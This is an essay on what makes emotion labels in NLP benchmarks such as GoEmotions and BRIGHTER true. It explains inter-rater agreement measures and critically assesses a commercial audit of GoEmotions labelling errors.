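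Suitable readers may also disagree. If 60 in 100 would see annoyance and 40 would see joy, the fact about the text is that split, which a yes-or-no label can't represent. A majority rule would give annoyance. BRIGHTER's rule can depart from the majority, because Muhammad and colleagues count an emotion as present if at least two raters gave it 1 or more on the 0-to-3 scale and the average is above 0.5. Suppose five raters score a text 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2 for anger. The average is 0.6, so the answer key records anger although most of the raters saw none. If the last rater had given 1 instead of 2, the average would be 0.4 and the key would record no anger.

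Basile, Cabitza and colleagues propose a related "intersubjectivity spectrum" that runs from the wholly subjective to the wholly objective. They regard both ends as ideals, since people who share a language never judge entirely privately and even a sensor's measurement depends on circumstances. They place tasks on the spectrum by how far raters agree. This can put a difficult diagnosis and a matter of taste at the same point, even though only the diagnosis has an answer that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

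On a third view, there are several truths, each relative to a reader. This view is attractive mainly because it protects minority readings. Fleisig and colleagues point out that a rater whose label is far from the group's average is biased in the statistical sense, but may belong to the community the text concerns and understand it better than everyone else. That is a good reason to keep the label, but it doesn't show that truth is relative, because a rater who understands a text better is more likely to be right about it.

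People often associate this view with perspectivism, whose leading definition concerns how a project handles its labels rather than whether they are true. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) call a project weakly perspectivist if it collects many judgments and then reduces them to one label, and strongly perspectivist if it keeps them all through training or testing. Someone who believes that only the writer's state can make a label true could still be a strong perspectivist and keep every label as evidence about that state.

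A relativist about truth also has to say what truth is relative to, and demographic groups look like a poor choice. Fleisig and colleagues cite work on hate speech in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation, taken one at a time, did not predict disagreement well. In another study, race did matter, as did social media use and opinions about toxic content. If truth is instead relative to each individual, a label becomes a report of one person's reaction, which can be true or false without a relativist theory of truth.

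Relativism also makes it hard to explain how readers correct themselves. Suppose a reader labels "Great, another update" as joy, and a friend points out that the writer has complained about updates all week. The reader will probably admit to misreading the post rather than say that it expressed joy until the friend spoke.

Aroyo and Welty's crowd truth method fits response-dependence better than it fits their remark about truth. They ask many people to label each sentence and count the votes for each label, so a post might get 8 votes for annoyance, 5 for joy and 2 for neutral. In their medical experiments, the overall distribution of answers stopped changing once about 15 people had labelled each sentence. If the votes on a single text stabilize in the same way, they measure a stable fact about how a crowd reads it.

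The remaining view is that labels are constructions that are good or bad for a purpose. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth results from choices about categories, labellers and rules, and that different choices would have produced a different one. They propose that reliability is "situated", meaning that a dataset is reliable only in a given context. In one of their examples, a model sorted the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types with 74% accuracy. After its developers merged the types into 5, a newly trained model reached 92%. Whether 5 types are enough depends on what the people choosing a rover's landing site need to know. GoEmotions scores also rose when Demszky and colleagues merged 27 emotions into 6.

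Alm (2011), which Plank discusses, similarly suggests that when a subjective language problem has no real ground truth, it may be more useful to ask whether a label is acceptable than whether it is right.

The intended use of a label can also influence raters. Fleisig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged either whether an outfit matched a description or whether it broke a dress code based on that description. They were less willing to say that the outfit broke the code than that it matched the description. Raters who expected a forum to delete angry posts might be similarly reluctant to label a post angry.

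A category that people constructed can still apply truly or falsely. Högberg and colleagues mention a much-used dataset that sorts mushrooms into edible and poisonous, and puts mushrooms of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. That was a sensible choice for people who might eat them, but each of those mushrooms is either poisonous or not. The label is useful to a forager largely because it tends to be true. Similarly, a benchmark's builder chooses whether to include a category for relief, but once relief is included and defined, some texts fit the definition and others don't.

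### What theories of emotion imply about categories

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a definition of emotion can aim to match ordinary usage or to be useful for theory, even if that conflicts with some ordinary intuitions. Benchmarks mostly use ordinary emotion words, and raters apply them in their ordinary senses, so a label can be true in that sense even if psychologists decide that the word doesn't name a single kind of state. But theories of emotion differ on whether there is a definite fact for the word to describe.

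Basic emotion theory, which Ekman championed, comes closest to justifying hard labels. If fear is a distinct evolved response with its own typical expression and bodily changes, then there is usually a definite answer to whether a writer was afraid. But the theory covers only a short list of emotions, and it gives no reason to expect a sharp boundary around GoEmotions categories such as realization. It also concerns the writer's state, which may not be clear from the text even when it is definite.

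In *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, Scarantino and Griffiths (2011) defend basic emotion theory but argue that everyday categories such as "anger" and "fear" don't correspond to biologically basic emotions, although some forms of anger and fear are biologically basic. Two angry writers could therefore be in quite different biological states. In *How to Define Emotions Scientifically*, Scarantino concludes that researchers can keep discrete categories only if they transform the traditional ones.

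Appraisal theorists explain emotions by how a person evaluates an event, for instance whether it is welcome, who is responsible and whether anything can be done about it. Someone who blames another person for a loss tends towards anger, and someone who blames themselves tends towards guilt. These evaluations come in degrees and combinations, so similar emotions have no sharp boundaries between them. There can still be a fact about what each writer felt, because each writer evaluates an event in a particular way. The theory also suggests that the readers missed the pride in the funeral description because they evaluated the aunt's death, while the writer was evaluating a task done well. More information about the writer's view of the event could have corrected them, which suggests that their reading was mistaken rather than equally true.

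Lisa Feldman Barrett's theory of constructed emotion rejects the idea that emotions are natural categories. In her view, the brain constructs each instance of emotion by using concepts learned from other people to interpret bodily sensations and the situation. No single bodily pattern marks all cases of anger, and cultures with different concepts can divide feelings differently. Barrett still considers emotions real. There can be a fact about how a writer experienced a particular moment, but a rater with different concepts may have no label that fits it.

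Alan Cowen and Dacher Keltner analysed people's reports of how short videos made them feel and found 27 varieties of emotion joined by gradual transitions, such as from anxiety to fear. In the semantic space they describe, an experience often lies between several named emotions, so a label of "fear" can be more or less accurate. The GoEmotions team drew on this research for its list of categories but recorded each one as present or absent, so a comment halfway between nervousness and fear has to be labelled as one, both or neither.

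Of these theories, only basic emotion theory offers much support for sharp categories, and only for a few emotions. But none of them implies that all readers' labels are equally good. Even where categories blend into one another, "joy" can be a false label for a text that expresses mostly fear, with some anxiety.

### A denied anger and a text without a writer's feeling

Suppose someone ends a message to a colleague with "Fine, do it your way. Nobody asks me anyway." Every reader sees anger. The writer sincerely says there was none. BRIGHTER contains a stranger case. For its Hindi and Marathi sets, which hold 3,666 and 3,515 texts, Muhammad and colleagues had people write emotive sentences on set topics such as family, and then added a few hundred sentences generated by ChatGPT. The four views lead to different verdicts on the angry-sounding message and the generated sentences:

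| What makes a label true | The message with the denied anger | A sentence generated by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's state | Anger is false, unless the writer is wrong about their own feelings | No emotion label is true, assuming that ChatGPT felt nothing |
| How suitable readers would respond | Anger is true | A label is true if suitable readers would see that emotion |
| Each reader's own truth | Anger is true for the readers and false for the writer | Each reader's label is true for that reader |
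| Usefulness for a purpose | Anger is a good label for predicting how the message will go down, and may be a bad one for a diary app | A label may help to teach a model emotional wording, but it is no evidence of anyone's feelings |

The writer's denial of anger is strong evidence, but it can be wrong, like any report of one's own feelings. People sometimes realise a day later that they were angry all along. Without further evidence, such as the writer's later view or what they did next, choosing the readers' label over the writer's denial just assumes that the readers are right. The denial carries more weight on Barrett's theory, since an unpleasant, agitated state that the writer never experienced as anger may not have been anger at all.

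As with the funeral description, the readers' agreement shows only which emotions they perceive. A program that matches their labels perfectly will repeat any mistakes they made about what the writers felt.

There is no hidden feeling behind the generated sentences for a label to match. Readers can still imagine a speaker and say what that speaker would feel, as they do with a character in a novel, and the phrase "might have felt" in BRIGHTER's definition allows this. The sentences that people wrote on request raise nearly the same problem. Someone asked for an emotive sentence about family may invent a grieving daughter while feeling bored, and the useful label is the daughter's grief. The labels in these two sets therefore make sense as descriptions of the emotion readers find in a text, but many of them are false if treated as records of felt emotion.

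### Whether perspectivism makes every label right

Perspectivists accept that some labels are wrong, although critics worry that if differing labels can all be right, nobody can ever be wrong. That objection applies to unrestricted relativism. Cabitza and colleagues expect some divergent labels to come from error, inattention or negligence, and list separating those from real subjectivity as an open problem. Plank excludes attention slips from human label variation by definition. Even Aroyo and Welty mark a worker as low quality if that worker consistently disagrees with the crowd and doesn't generally agree with any other worker.

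Keeping a label in a dataset also does not mean endorsing it. A historian keeps a false witness statement because it may be useful to know what the witness said. A dataset can keep the single vote for grief on a cheerful birthday message for the same reason, and its users can still call that vote a mistake.

Fleisig and colleagues explain how several labels can be right for the same item while others are wrong. A painting of a bird can reasonably be labelled "painting" or "bird", but not "cat". For an emotional text, the words, the context and the category definitions limit which labels are reasonable. "I can't believe she came" could express delight or dismay, but nothing in it suggests gratitude for a birthday present. Someone who labels it gratitude has made a mistake, even if there is no single right answer.

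The charge is stronger against perspectivists who don't state these limits, and according to Fleisig and colleagues, they usually don't. If the majority decides which readings are acceptable, perspectivists are back to the majority vote they wanted to replace, and a minority reading can again be excluded merely because few people share it. If the researchers decide, they need reasons that another researcher could dispute, such as the definition of a category or a fact about the writer's situation. Sarcasm is a hard case for any such limit. A rater who labels "Great, another update" as annoyance can seem to have misread "great" until somebody reads the writer's earlier posts.

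## How agreement between raters is measured

The usual agreement statistics count a mismatch between raters the same way whether one of them made a mistake or the text supports two readings. The simplest is observed agreement, the share of texts to which two raters gave the same label.

Observed agreement is hard to interpret because raters also agree by chance, especially when most answers are no. If two people each tick fear on a random tenth of the comments without reading any, they will both tick it on about 1% and both leave it blank on about 81%, so they will agree on about 82%.

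### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters get beyond the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance and negative for agreement below chance. Chance agreement is calculated from how often each rater uses the label. In this invented example, two raters read the same 100 comments and decide whether each one expresses fear and whether it expresses joy.

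| | Fear | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Comments marked by each rater | 10 | 50 |
| Marked by both | 4 | 44 |
| Marked by only one | 12 | 12 |
| Marked by neither | 84 | 44 |
| Observed agreement | .88 | .88 |
| Chance agreement | .82 | .50 |
| Cohen's kappa | .33 | .76 |

The raters disagreed on 12 of the 100 comments for fear and 12 for joy, so they agreed on 88% in both cases. If they had assigned labels at random, at the same rates, their expected agreement would have been 82% for fear and 50% for joy. Kappa is therefore (.88 − .82) / (1 − .82) = .33 for fear and (.88 − .50) / (1 − .50) = .76 for joy.

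Cohen's kappa is for two raters and estimates chance agreement from how often each rater uses each label. Fleiss' kappa has the same form but pools the raters' label rates, so it works for any number of raters, and different people can rate different texts. The two values differ when raters use a label at different rates. If one rater marks joy on 30 of 100 comments and another marks it on the same 30 and 40 more, they agree on 60. Chance agreement is .42 with separate rates and .50 with pooled rates, so Cohen's kappa is .31 and Fleiss' kappa is .20.

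Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Expected disagreement is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole set would differ. For fear it is just over .18, so alpha is 1 − .12 / .18, or about .34, nearly the same as kappa. Alpha is more flexible than kappa because it allows for missing ratings and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two answers. On a valence scale, for example, ratings of 2 and 4 can count as a larger disagreement than ratings of 2 and 3.

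### Rare emotions

Kappa is lower for rarer emotions even when raters are equally accurate, which can explain why fear scores so much lower than joy for the same number of mismatches. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, consider raters who know the right answer but record the wrong one 10% of the time. Two such raters agree on 82% of texts regardless of how common the emotion is. By their formula, kappa is .64 if half the texts carry the emotion, .53 if a fifth do and .25 if a twentieth do.

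The raters are equally careful in all three cases, so kappa is a poor measure of care. But the drop in kappa does reflect less reliable labels. When only 5 texts in 100 carry the emotion, each rater ticks about 14, and around two thirds of those ticks are errors. The ticks are therefore less useful for finding frightened writers than they would be if fear were common.

Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. Gwet's AC1 is .85 for fear and .76 for joy in the example above, which reverses the order. A version of kappa that fixes chance agreement at one half gives .76 for both. Both alternatives have drawbacks. In Menzner and Leidner's simulations, AC1 averaged .53 for raters who ignored the text and ticked a label at random a fifth of the time. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results and reporting it with the observed agreement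 and the frequency of each label.

This also makes verbal grades for kappa unreliable. *NepEMO* (2025), a set of Nepali Reddit posts with emotion labels from three raters, calls a Fleiss' kappa from .61 to .80 "good" and anything higher "almost perfect". Its own agreement is almost perfect on that scale. But the raters had already resolved conflicts over several phases of annotation, so the figure can't be compared with the agreement of raters who never discussed their labels.

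### Texts with several labels

Standard kappa coefficients assume that each rater picks exactly one category for each text. On a multi-label benchmark, one rater may tick three emotions and another only one, so researchers usually treat each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question and calculate one coefficient per emotion.

That workaround doesn't account for how the emotions relate to each other. If one rater ticks anger and another ticks annoyance, they mismatch on both, just as if they had ticked anger and joy. Averaging across emotions is also a problem, because most of the agreement is then about emotions that neither rater had reason to consider. If one rater chooses anger and the other chooses sadness from the 28 GoEmotions categories, they give the same answer on 26 of them, which is 93% agreement. With a list of seven, they would match on five, or 71%.

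Menzner and Leidner give a real case in which three people chose from 31 types of bias for four news sentences. The raters agreed on 91% of the individual decisions, but that figure included 20 types that nobody had used. Without those 20, agreement was 76%. The pooled kappa was .23 with or without them, because labels that never occur have no weight in it. Rare labels have little weight for the same reason. Pooling fear and joy from the example gives .65, though the plain average of their kappas, .33 and .76, is about .55.

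Jaccard overlap ignores labels that neither rater chose. It is the number of labels two raters share divided by the number that either chose, so a rater who ticks anger and disgust has an overlap of .5 with one who ticks only anger. Researchers can report it directly or use it to define the distance in Krippendorff's alpha, which adds a correction for chance. A related measure, MASI, gives less credit than Jaccard for partial matches, but the reduction is smaller when one rater's labels are a subset of the other's.

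Overlap still depends on the words raters have available. Ohman and Koufakou (2026), in *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation*, describe two examples from the three assistants who labelled *The Old Man and the Sea* with Plutchik's eight emotions. For "Chew it well, he thought, and get all the juices", one assistant chose disgust, anger and anticipation. Another chose anger and anticipation and wrote in "determination". Their overlap is two thirds if only the eight emotions count and one half if the written word counts too. Elsewhere, one of them chose anticipation and fear, while the other chose none of the eight and wrote in "pessimism". Their overlap there is zero, although pessimism is arguably a mixture of anticipation and fear.

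Agreement can also be measured with per-emotion F1, which treats one rater's labels as the answer key and the other's as a program's output. Swapping the raters gives the same result. In the worked example, F1 is .40 for fear and .88 for joy. F1 leaves out the comments that neither rater marked, but it doesn't correct for chance. Raters who ticked at random would still get about .10 for fear and .50 for joy, so common emotions keep some of their advantage.

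### Figures by emotion

Demszky and colleagues preferred correlation to kappa for measuring agreement in GoEmotions, partly because the number of raters varied between comments. Like Buechel and Hahn, they correlated each rater's judgments with the average of the other raters' judgments, separately for each emotion. They also calculated Cohen's kappa from two randomly chosen ratings per comment. The table lists the emotions from highest to lowest kappa.

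| Emotion | Correlation | Kappa | Emotion | Correlation | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gratitude | .645 | .749 | Desire | .177 | .251 |
| Love | .446 | .555 | Disgust | .192 | .241 |
| Amusement | .482 | .474 | Disapproval | .274 | .234 |
| Admiration | .535 | .468 | Excitement | .193 | .222 |
| Fear | .266 | .394 | Embarrassment | .177 | .218 |
| Curiosity | .418 | .366 | Annoyance | .193 | .192 |
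| Remorse | .178 | .358 | Approval | .385 | .187 |
| Sadness | .346 | .336 | Relief | .172 | .185 |
| Surprise | .275 | .331 | Disappointment | .186 | .184 |
| Anger | .207 | .307 | Realization | .194 | .155 |
| Joy | .296 | .301 | Pride | .163 | .148 |
| Optimism | .322 | .300 | Nervousness | .164 | .144 |
| Confusion | .217 | .270 | Grief | .162 | .095 |
| Caring | .237 | .252 | | | |

The median kappa is .25, which is low for a dataset in which at least two raters chose the same label for 94% of comments. Only gratitude and love are above .5. Frequency explains only part of the pattern, since fear is fairly rare but has the fifth-highest kappa, and annoyance is common but ranks twentieth.

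The two measures correlate at .85, but they rank some emotions very differently. Approval ranks 6th by correlation and 21st by kappa, while remorse ranks 21st by correlation and 7th by kappa. One possible reason is that the correlation weights all raters equally, however many comments they rated, and some raters may have seen very few that expressed remorse. A rater's correlation with the average of the other raters also rises with the number of other raters, so the GoEmotions figures can't be compared with the .53 that Buechel and Hahn got with 80 raters.

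The figures for *The Old Man and the Sea* are lower still. Ohman and Koufakou calculated Krippendorff's alpha for the presence or absence of each emotion:

| Emotion | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Sadness | .28 |
| Anticipation | .22 |
| Surprise | .21 |
| Joy | .20 |
| Anger | .17 |
| Disgust | .16 |
| Fear | .16 |
| Trust | .09 |

They include these alpha values mainly because reviewers keep asking for them, and to show how badly the measure suits the task. The assistant who left most passages blank probably lowered the values. Alpha can handle missing ratings, but someone has to decide which blanks are missing ratings and which mean "no emotion". The two assistants who labelled most of the book had an average F1 of .38 with each other across the eight emotions, or .49 on the passages that the third had also labelled.

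### The reliability of a combined label

Low agreement between individuals does not make an answer key unreliable, because a key usually combines several people's labels and their individual quirks partly cancel out. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who publish combined ratings should report the reliability of the combination as well as that of single ratings. For averages, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts one from the other:

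reliability of the average of k raters = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one rater's ratings. Wong and Paritosh tested the idea on WordSim-353, a benchmark in which 13 people rated the similarity of 353 word pairs. The reliability of a single rating was .59, so the formula gives 13 × .59 / (1 + 12 × .59), or .95, for the average of all 13. They then had new people rate all the pairs in two rounds, with 13 ratings per pair in each. Between the two rounds, alpha was .574 for single ratings and .940 for the 13-rater averages.

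If kappa stands in for r, the same arithmetic puts the reliability of three raters' combined judgment in GoEmotions at roughly .90 for gratitude, .50 for caring and .24 for grief. Reaching .80 for grief would take 39 raters per comment. These figures apply to the share of raters who chose the emotion, not to the yes-or-no gold label. According to Wong and Paritosh, no known formula covers majority votes, and rounding a vote share to yes or no generally loses information. Adding raters also can't remove an error they all share, such as missing the pride in the funeral description.

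### BRIGHTER and its split halves

Researchers can also estimate the reliability of combined scores by randomly splitting each item's ratings into two halves, combining each half separately and correlating the results. They repeat this many times and average the correlations. In *WorryWords*, Mohammad (2024) did this for 44,450 English words that people had rated from −3 (very calm) to 3 (very anxious), with an average of 8.5 ratings per word, and found a split-half correlation of .89. This understates the reliability of the full scores because each half contains only half the ratings. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this and gives .94. *Emotion Representation Mapping for Automatic Lexicon Construction (Mostly) Performs on Human Level* (2018) uses the formula to compare emotion ratings from studies with different numbers of participants, since split-half correlations depend heavily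 on that number.

For labels that fall into classes, Mohammad proposed the split-half class match percentage, the share of items that both halves put in the same class. It depends strongly on how many classes there are:

| Classes | Match if scores were random | Match in WorryWords |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 89% |
| 3 | 33% | 87% |
| 5 | 20% | 78% |
| 10 | 10% | 62% |

Many of the mismatches occur when two similar averages fall on either side of a class boundary. With ten classes, the halves' scores fell in the same class 62% of the time but were less than one class width apart 85% of the time.

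Muhammad and colleagues adopted this measure for BRIGHTER. Its 28 datasets differ a lot in how many people rated each text. The English dataset used 122 raters from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, and 5 to 30 of them rated each text. Such sites have too few speakers of many other languages, so the team recruited fluent speakers directly. In at least eleven languages the same three people rated every text, and each Tatar text has only two raters. Raters chose among Ekman's six emotions and neutral. The team assigned final scores on the 0-to-3 strength scale only for the ten languages where five or more people had rated most texts.

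They report class match percentages above 60% "for n=2" and conclude that the annotations are reliable. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (2025), which describes a competition on the same data, reports percentages from 60% to more than 90% and treats them as a sign of high quality.

The lower end of that range is weak evidence of agreement. The body of the BRIGHTER paper defines n as the number of parts into which the ratings are split, so n = 2 means two halves. The appendix, like Mohammad, uses n for the number of score classes. On that reading, n = 2 is the coarsest possible test, and 60% is barely better than the 50% match expected from random scores. The appendix also divides a range from −3 to 3, which fits Mohammad's word scores but not BRIGHTER's ratings, which run from 0 to 3.

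Under either reading, the percentage isn't corrected for chance, which matters more for BRIGHTER than for WorryWords because any one emotion is absent from most BRIGHTER texts. If two halves of the raters each marked an emotion as present on a random 15% of texts, they would match on about 75% of texts. A reader therefore needs to know how frequent each emotion is to tell whether 60%, or even 80%, is good. The percentage also differs from the rate at which individual raters agree, although it is close to that rate when there are only three raters, because one person is then compared with two. The Emakhuwa texts are translations of the Mozambican Portuguese ones and have the same score, so the score isn't independent evidence of how Emakhuwa speakers read them.

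### How the options change the score

Agreement also depends on what raters can choose. Niu, El-Tawil and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Emotion Annotations in the Era of Large Language Models*, had three separate groups of 29 people label the same sample of nearly 500 GoEmotions comments. One group chose from 11 emotions and another from 30. The third chose from the same 30, but for each comment GPT-4 first removed the emotions it classified as definitely absent, which cut the list by more than 70%. Three people from each group labelled each comment and could say when they would have preferred a different word.

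| Options | Average Jaccard overlap | Comments on which raters felt restricted | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 emotions | .29 | 33.5% | 18.0 |
| 30 emotions | .20 | 11.6% | 25.0 |
| 30 cut down by GPT-4 | .28 | 13.9% | 17.4 |

The list of 11 is better on overlap alone, but raters wanted another word on a third of the comments, so some of that agreement came from the lack of alternatives. A rater who sees relief and another who sees gratitude may both tick joy if the list has neither.

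The shortened list seems to combine the advantages of both, and it kept about 90% of the labels that raters had chosen from the full 30. It's less clear that the labels became more reliable, because shorter lists produce more agreement by chance. Two people who each pick one emotion at random will match about 3% of the time with 30 options, 9% with 11 and at least 11% with the shortened lists, which had fewer than nine on average. Niu and colleagues warn against comparing the overlaps directly, and they didn't correct for chance. Part of the agreement also comes from GPT-4, because every rater of a comment saw the same options it had selected. If the model had wrongly removed an emotion, no rater could have chosen it.

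### Asking for the most and the least

In best-worst scaling, raters see four items at a time, such as four tweets, and pick the one that expresses the most anger and the one that expresses the least. These two choices determine five of the six possible comparisons between the items, all except the one between the two middle items. Each item appears in several sets of four, and its score is usually the share of times raters chose it as most angry minus the share of times they chose it as least angry.

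Kappa and alpha don't suit answers in which raters compare the intensity of an emotion. If two tweets are about equally angry, raters should split between them, and *Emotion Intensities in Tweets* (2017) calls that disagreement a useful signal because it places the tweets close together on the scale. Researchers instead check whether repeating the procedure would give similar scores, by splitting the judgments in half and correlating the scores from each half. These correlations were between .84 and .88 for fear, joy and sadness in tweets. For single words, *Word Affect Intensities* (2017) gives .91 as a lower bound, because each set of scores used only half the judgments.

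These figures are much higher than the kappas for GoEmotions, but they describe a ranking based on combined scores rather than individual raters' decisions about whether an emotion is present. Raters must pick the angriest of four tweets even if all four are cheerful. Using such scores as yes-or-no labels requires a cut-off. Demszky and colleagues used .5 for a set of tweets scored for emotional intensity.

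High reliability also doesn't require that the items mean anything. In *"splink" is happy and "phrouth" is scary* (2022), raters used best-worst scaling to judge the emotional intensity of invented words, and the split-half correlations were strong, probably because people hear real words in the invented ones. The scores are good evidence of what English readers associate with "phrouth", but no one could use them to infer what a writer felt.

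### The same rater twice

A kappa of .30 between two raters could mean that each is consistent but they see emotion differently, or that each would change many of their own answers a month later. Researchers can distinguish these cases by giving raters some of the same texts again after a delay. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) describes Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between stability (a rater's consistency with their own earlier answers), reproducibility (agreement between raters), and accuracy (closeness to a given standard). Low stability harms the other two.

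The papers on GoEmotions and BRIGHTER report no such repeat. Studies of other judgments suggest the results could go either way. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two texts were on a five-point scale. They agreed poorly with each other about similarity of meaning, with an alpha of .33. But when raters saw a pair again much later, with the texts in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. This suggests stable differences between people, though one point is a large margin on that scale.

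An expert reader of three Sumerian myths was less consistent. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), the reader divided each myth into segments, gave each segment one of seven labels, and repeated the task months later. The boundaries fell in much the same places, but the segment labels differed in all three myths. Both runs followed much the same sequence of labels, one step apart, so the changes weren't random. In emotion labelling, this would be like noticing the same turns in a story but calling the first one "fear" in January and "anticipation" in June.

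Raters can also agree more when they score the same texts again. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes two people who scored 250 texts a second time for how subjective they were. The raters' first scores had correlated weakly at best, but their second scores correlated at .68. The correlation between first and second scores was only .58 for one rater and .42 for the other, so the two agreed more with each other than with their own earlier judgments. They probably came to understand the task in a similar way, since their second scores would not have converged if they had merely been careless both times. If so, the low agreement in the first round was partly due to inexperience.

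*How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) examines this kind of learning for techniques of social influence. Each rater labelled a set of texts before and after the main round, and the study used Krippendorff's alpha with Jaccard distance to measure both agreement between raters and each rater's agreement with themselves. An emotion benchmark could do the same, and using one coefficient for both would make the results easy to compare. If raters agreed with each other at an alpha of .30 and with their own earlier labels at .35, differences between people would explain little of the disagreement. If their agreement with their own labels were .80 instead, those differences would explain most of it.

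Having raters label the same items twice takes time and money, and tired or bored raters may relax their standards on the second pass, which would make them look less consistent than they are. If the delay between passes is short and raters remember their first labels, they will look more consistent than they are.

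## Telling mistakes from legitimate differences

A rater who gives a text the same label months later may only be repeating a mistake, such as taking swearing for anger. In *Another Approach to Agreement Measurement and Prediction with Emotion Annotations* (Du and Hoste, 2025), one rater labelled 94 short clips from YouTube videos, then labelled them again 114 and 290 days later. The rater vaguely remembered some of the clips but none of the labels, and still matched their own earlier labels more often than two different people matched each other. So some of the disagreement between people comes from lasting differences between them. Those could be differences in judgment or only in how much slang each person knows, and a rater's consistency doesn't show which.

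### Where disagreement comes from

Kucharski's *When is the 'ground truth' not quite the whole truth?* discusses a GoEmotions comment, "Good because I've been waiting since September!", that five raters labelled in five different ways. One chose excitement and joy, one approval and relief, one approval and desire, one admiration, and one gratitude. Only approval got two votes, so it is the only label in the answer key, although no rater chose it alone.

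One or two of these labels may be mistakes. A tired rater might click the wrong box or read only half a sentence, but would correct the label on a second look. Admiration is the most likely mistake, since the comment doesn't obviously praise anyone.

Missing context probably explains more. The comment is a reply, and the raters never saw what it replied to. The writer was excited if someone had announced a game's release date, but relieved if someone had announced a refund. Each rater had to imagine a situation, and several of the labels may be right for the situations they imagined. *Context Unlocks Emotions* (2023) tried to fill such gaps by using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to pick out GoEmotions comments that lacked context and write context for them. This can clarify which emotion would fit a given situation, but the situation is still a guess, as it was for the raters.

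Context doesn't help a rater who doesn't know the words. Someone who doesn't know that "bae" is a term of affection would have trouble labelling a comment that calls a person bae, even after reading the whole thread.

Vague instructions also cause disagreement. GoEmotions raters had to tick the emotions they were reasonably confident about. One person may take that to mean the main emotion, and another may take it to mean everything the text hints at. In Kucharski's example, three raters ticked two emotions and two ticked one.

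Some emotion categories overlap so much that two labels can both be correct. In crowd-enVENT, the collection of event descriptions, one writer recalled finally mastering a song on the guitar and labelled the emotion joy, while all five readers chose pride. In Du and Hoste's clips, the most common mix-up was between contentment and joy. People who choose different words for an emotion often agree on how pleasant it is. When Du and Hoste's raters saw only the text, two raters' scores on a five-point scale from negative to positive matched 53% of the time and differed by one point another 40% of the time.

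Finally, raters may have the same context, vocabulary and instructions and still read a text differently. One reader can find "I wish you well" at the end of a break-up message generous while another finds it cold, without either having missed anything.

Slips and misread idioms are the rater's mistakes. Missing context and vague instructions are failures by the benchmark's designers, and they can lead a rater to a sensible guess that is still wrong about what the writer felt. When categories overlap or a text has more than one reasonable reading, there may be no mistake to correct. Most disagreements have several of these causes, which makes it hard to count the mistakes in a dataset.

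### The Surge AI audit

Surge AI, a company that sells data labelling, tried to count the labelling mistakes in GoEmotions. It asked its own workers whether the recorded emotion was "reasonably accurate" for each of 1,000 random comments, and they found strong errors in 308. The Next Web (2022) reported the result that July. The paper by Demszky and colleagues, by contrast, describes the annotations as high quality. Sampling error is not a serious problem with 1,000 random comments, and the true share of labels that these workers would reject is probably between 28% and 34%. It is harder to tell whether they were right to reject those labels.

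Surge AI published 25 examples with its own guesses at what went wrong. It blamed profanity, English idioms, sarcasm, basic English, American politics and Reddit memes. The examples are not equally convincing:

| Comment | Label in GoEmotions | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "These 2 are repulsive little kids" | approval | Plain mistake, since no ordinary context makes this approval |
| "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" | anger | Plain mistake, because this is a cheer |
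| "hell yeah my brother" | annoyance | Plain mistake of the same sort |
| "Yay, cold McDonald's. My favorite." | love | Almost certainly a mistake, because the rater missed the sarcasm |
| "you almost blew my fucking mind there." | annoyance | Open, since "almost" could make this friendly or mocking |
| "Hi dying, I'm dad!" | neutral | Defensible, since a stock joke may express little emotion |
| "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" | neutral | Probably wrong, but the writer could be cheering or jeering |
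| "his traps hide the fucking sun" | neutral and anger | Unreadable without the forum it came from |

The last comment came from a bodybuilding forum, under a photograph of a man with enormous trapezius muscles, or "traps". It is obviously a joke or a compliment when seen with the photograph. Without it, raters should have chosen neutral, as the GoEmotions instructions required when they were unsure. Anger was a guess, perhaps prompted by the swearing. Surge AI gives another example, a call for jail time based on a person's race, which would mean one thing in a forum about law and another in a forum about inventing fantasy worlds.

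The plain mistakes matter because they remained after the raters' votes were combined. GoEmotions keeps a label only if at least two raters chose it, so if Surge AI sampled the combined labels, as its examples suggest, at least two people labelled "LETS FUCKING GOOOOO" as anger. Voting removes most slips, because raters rarely make the same one, but it doesn't remove a misunderstanding that several raters share.

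Still, the figure of 308 is weaker than it looks, for several reasons:

- Surge AI had a commercial interest in the result. Its article goes on to describe how its own workforce relabelled the data and invites readers to become customers.
- The workers judged labels they could already see. Someone who sees "approval" next to a comment may talk themselves into it, or may look harder for a fault than they would if choosing freely from 28 options. The direction of the effect is unclear, but either way this is not the same as an independent second labelling.
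- Surge AI didn't report how many workers checked each comment, how often they agreed with one another, or what counted as a strong error. Given how often GoEmotions raters disagreed, a second team of checkers would probably have rejected a somewhat different set of comments.
- Nobody asked the writers. The audit compares one group of readers with another, and the second group's familiarity with Reddit makes it a better judge of slang but not an authority on what "KAMALA 2020!!!!!!" meant to the person who typed it.

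The audit also can't establish why the errors happened. Surge AI attributes them to missing context and the choice of raters from India. Both explanations are plausible, but the original raters differed from Surge AI's workers in both respects, and probably in pay, training and software too. Separating the causes would require one group of American Reddit users to label the comments without context and one group of Indian raters to label them in their threads. Neither explanation fits the error on "These 2 are repulsive little kids" well, and Surge AI had no explanation for it beyond poor quality control.

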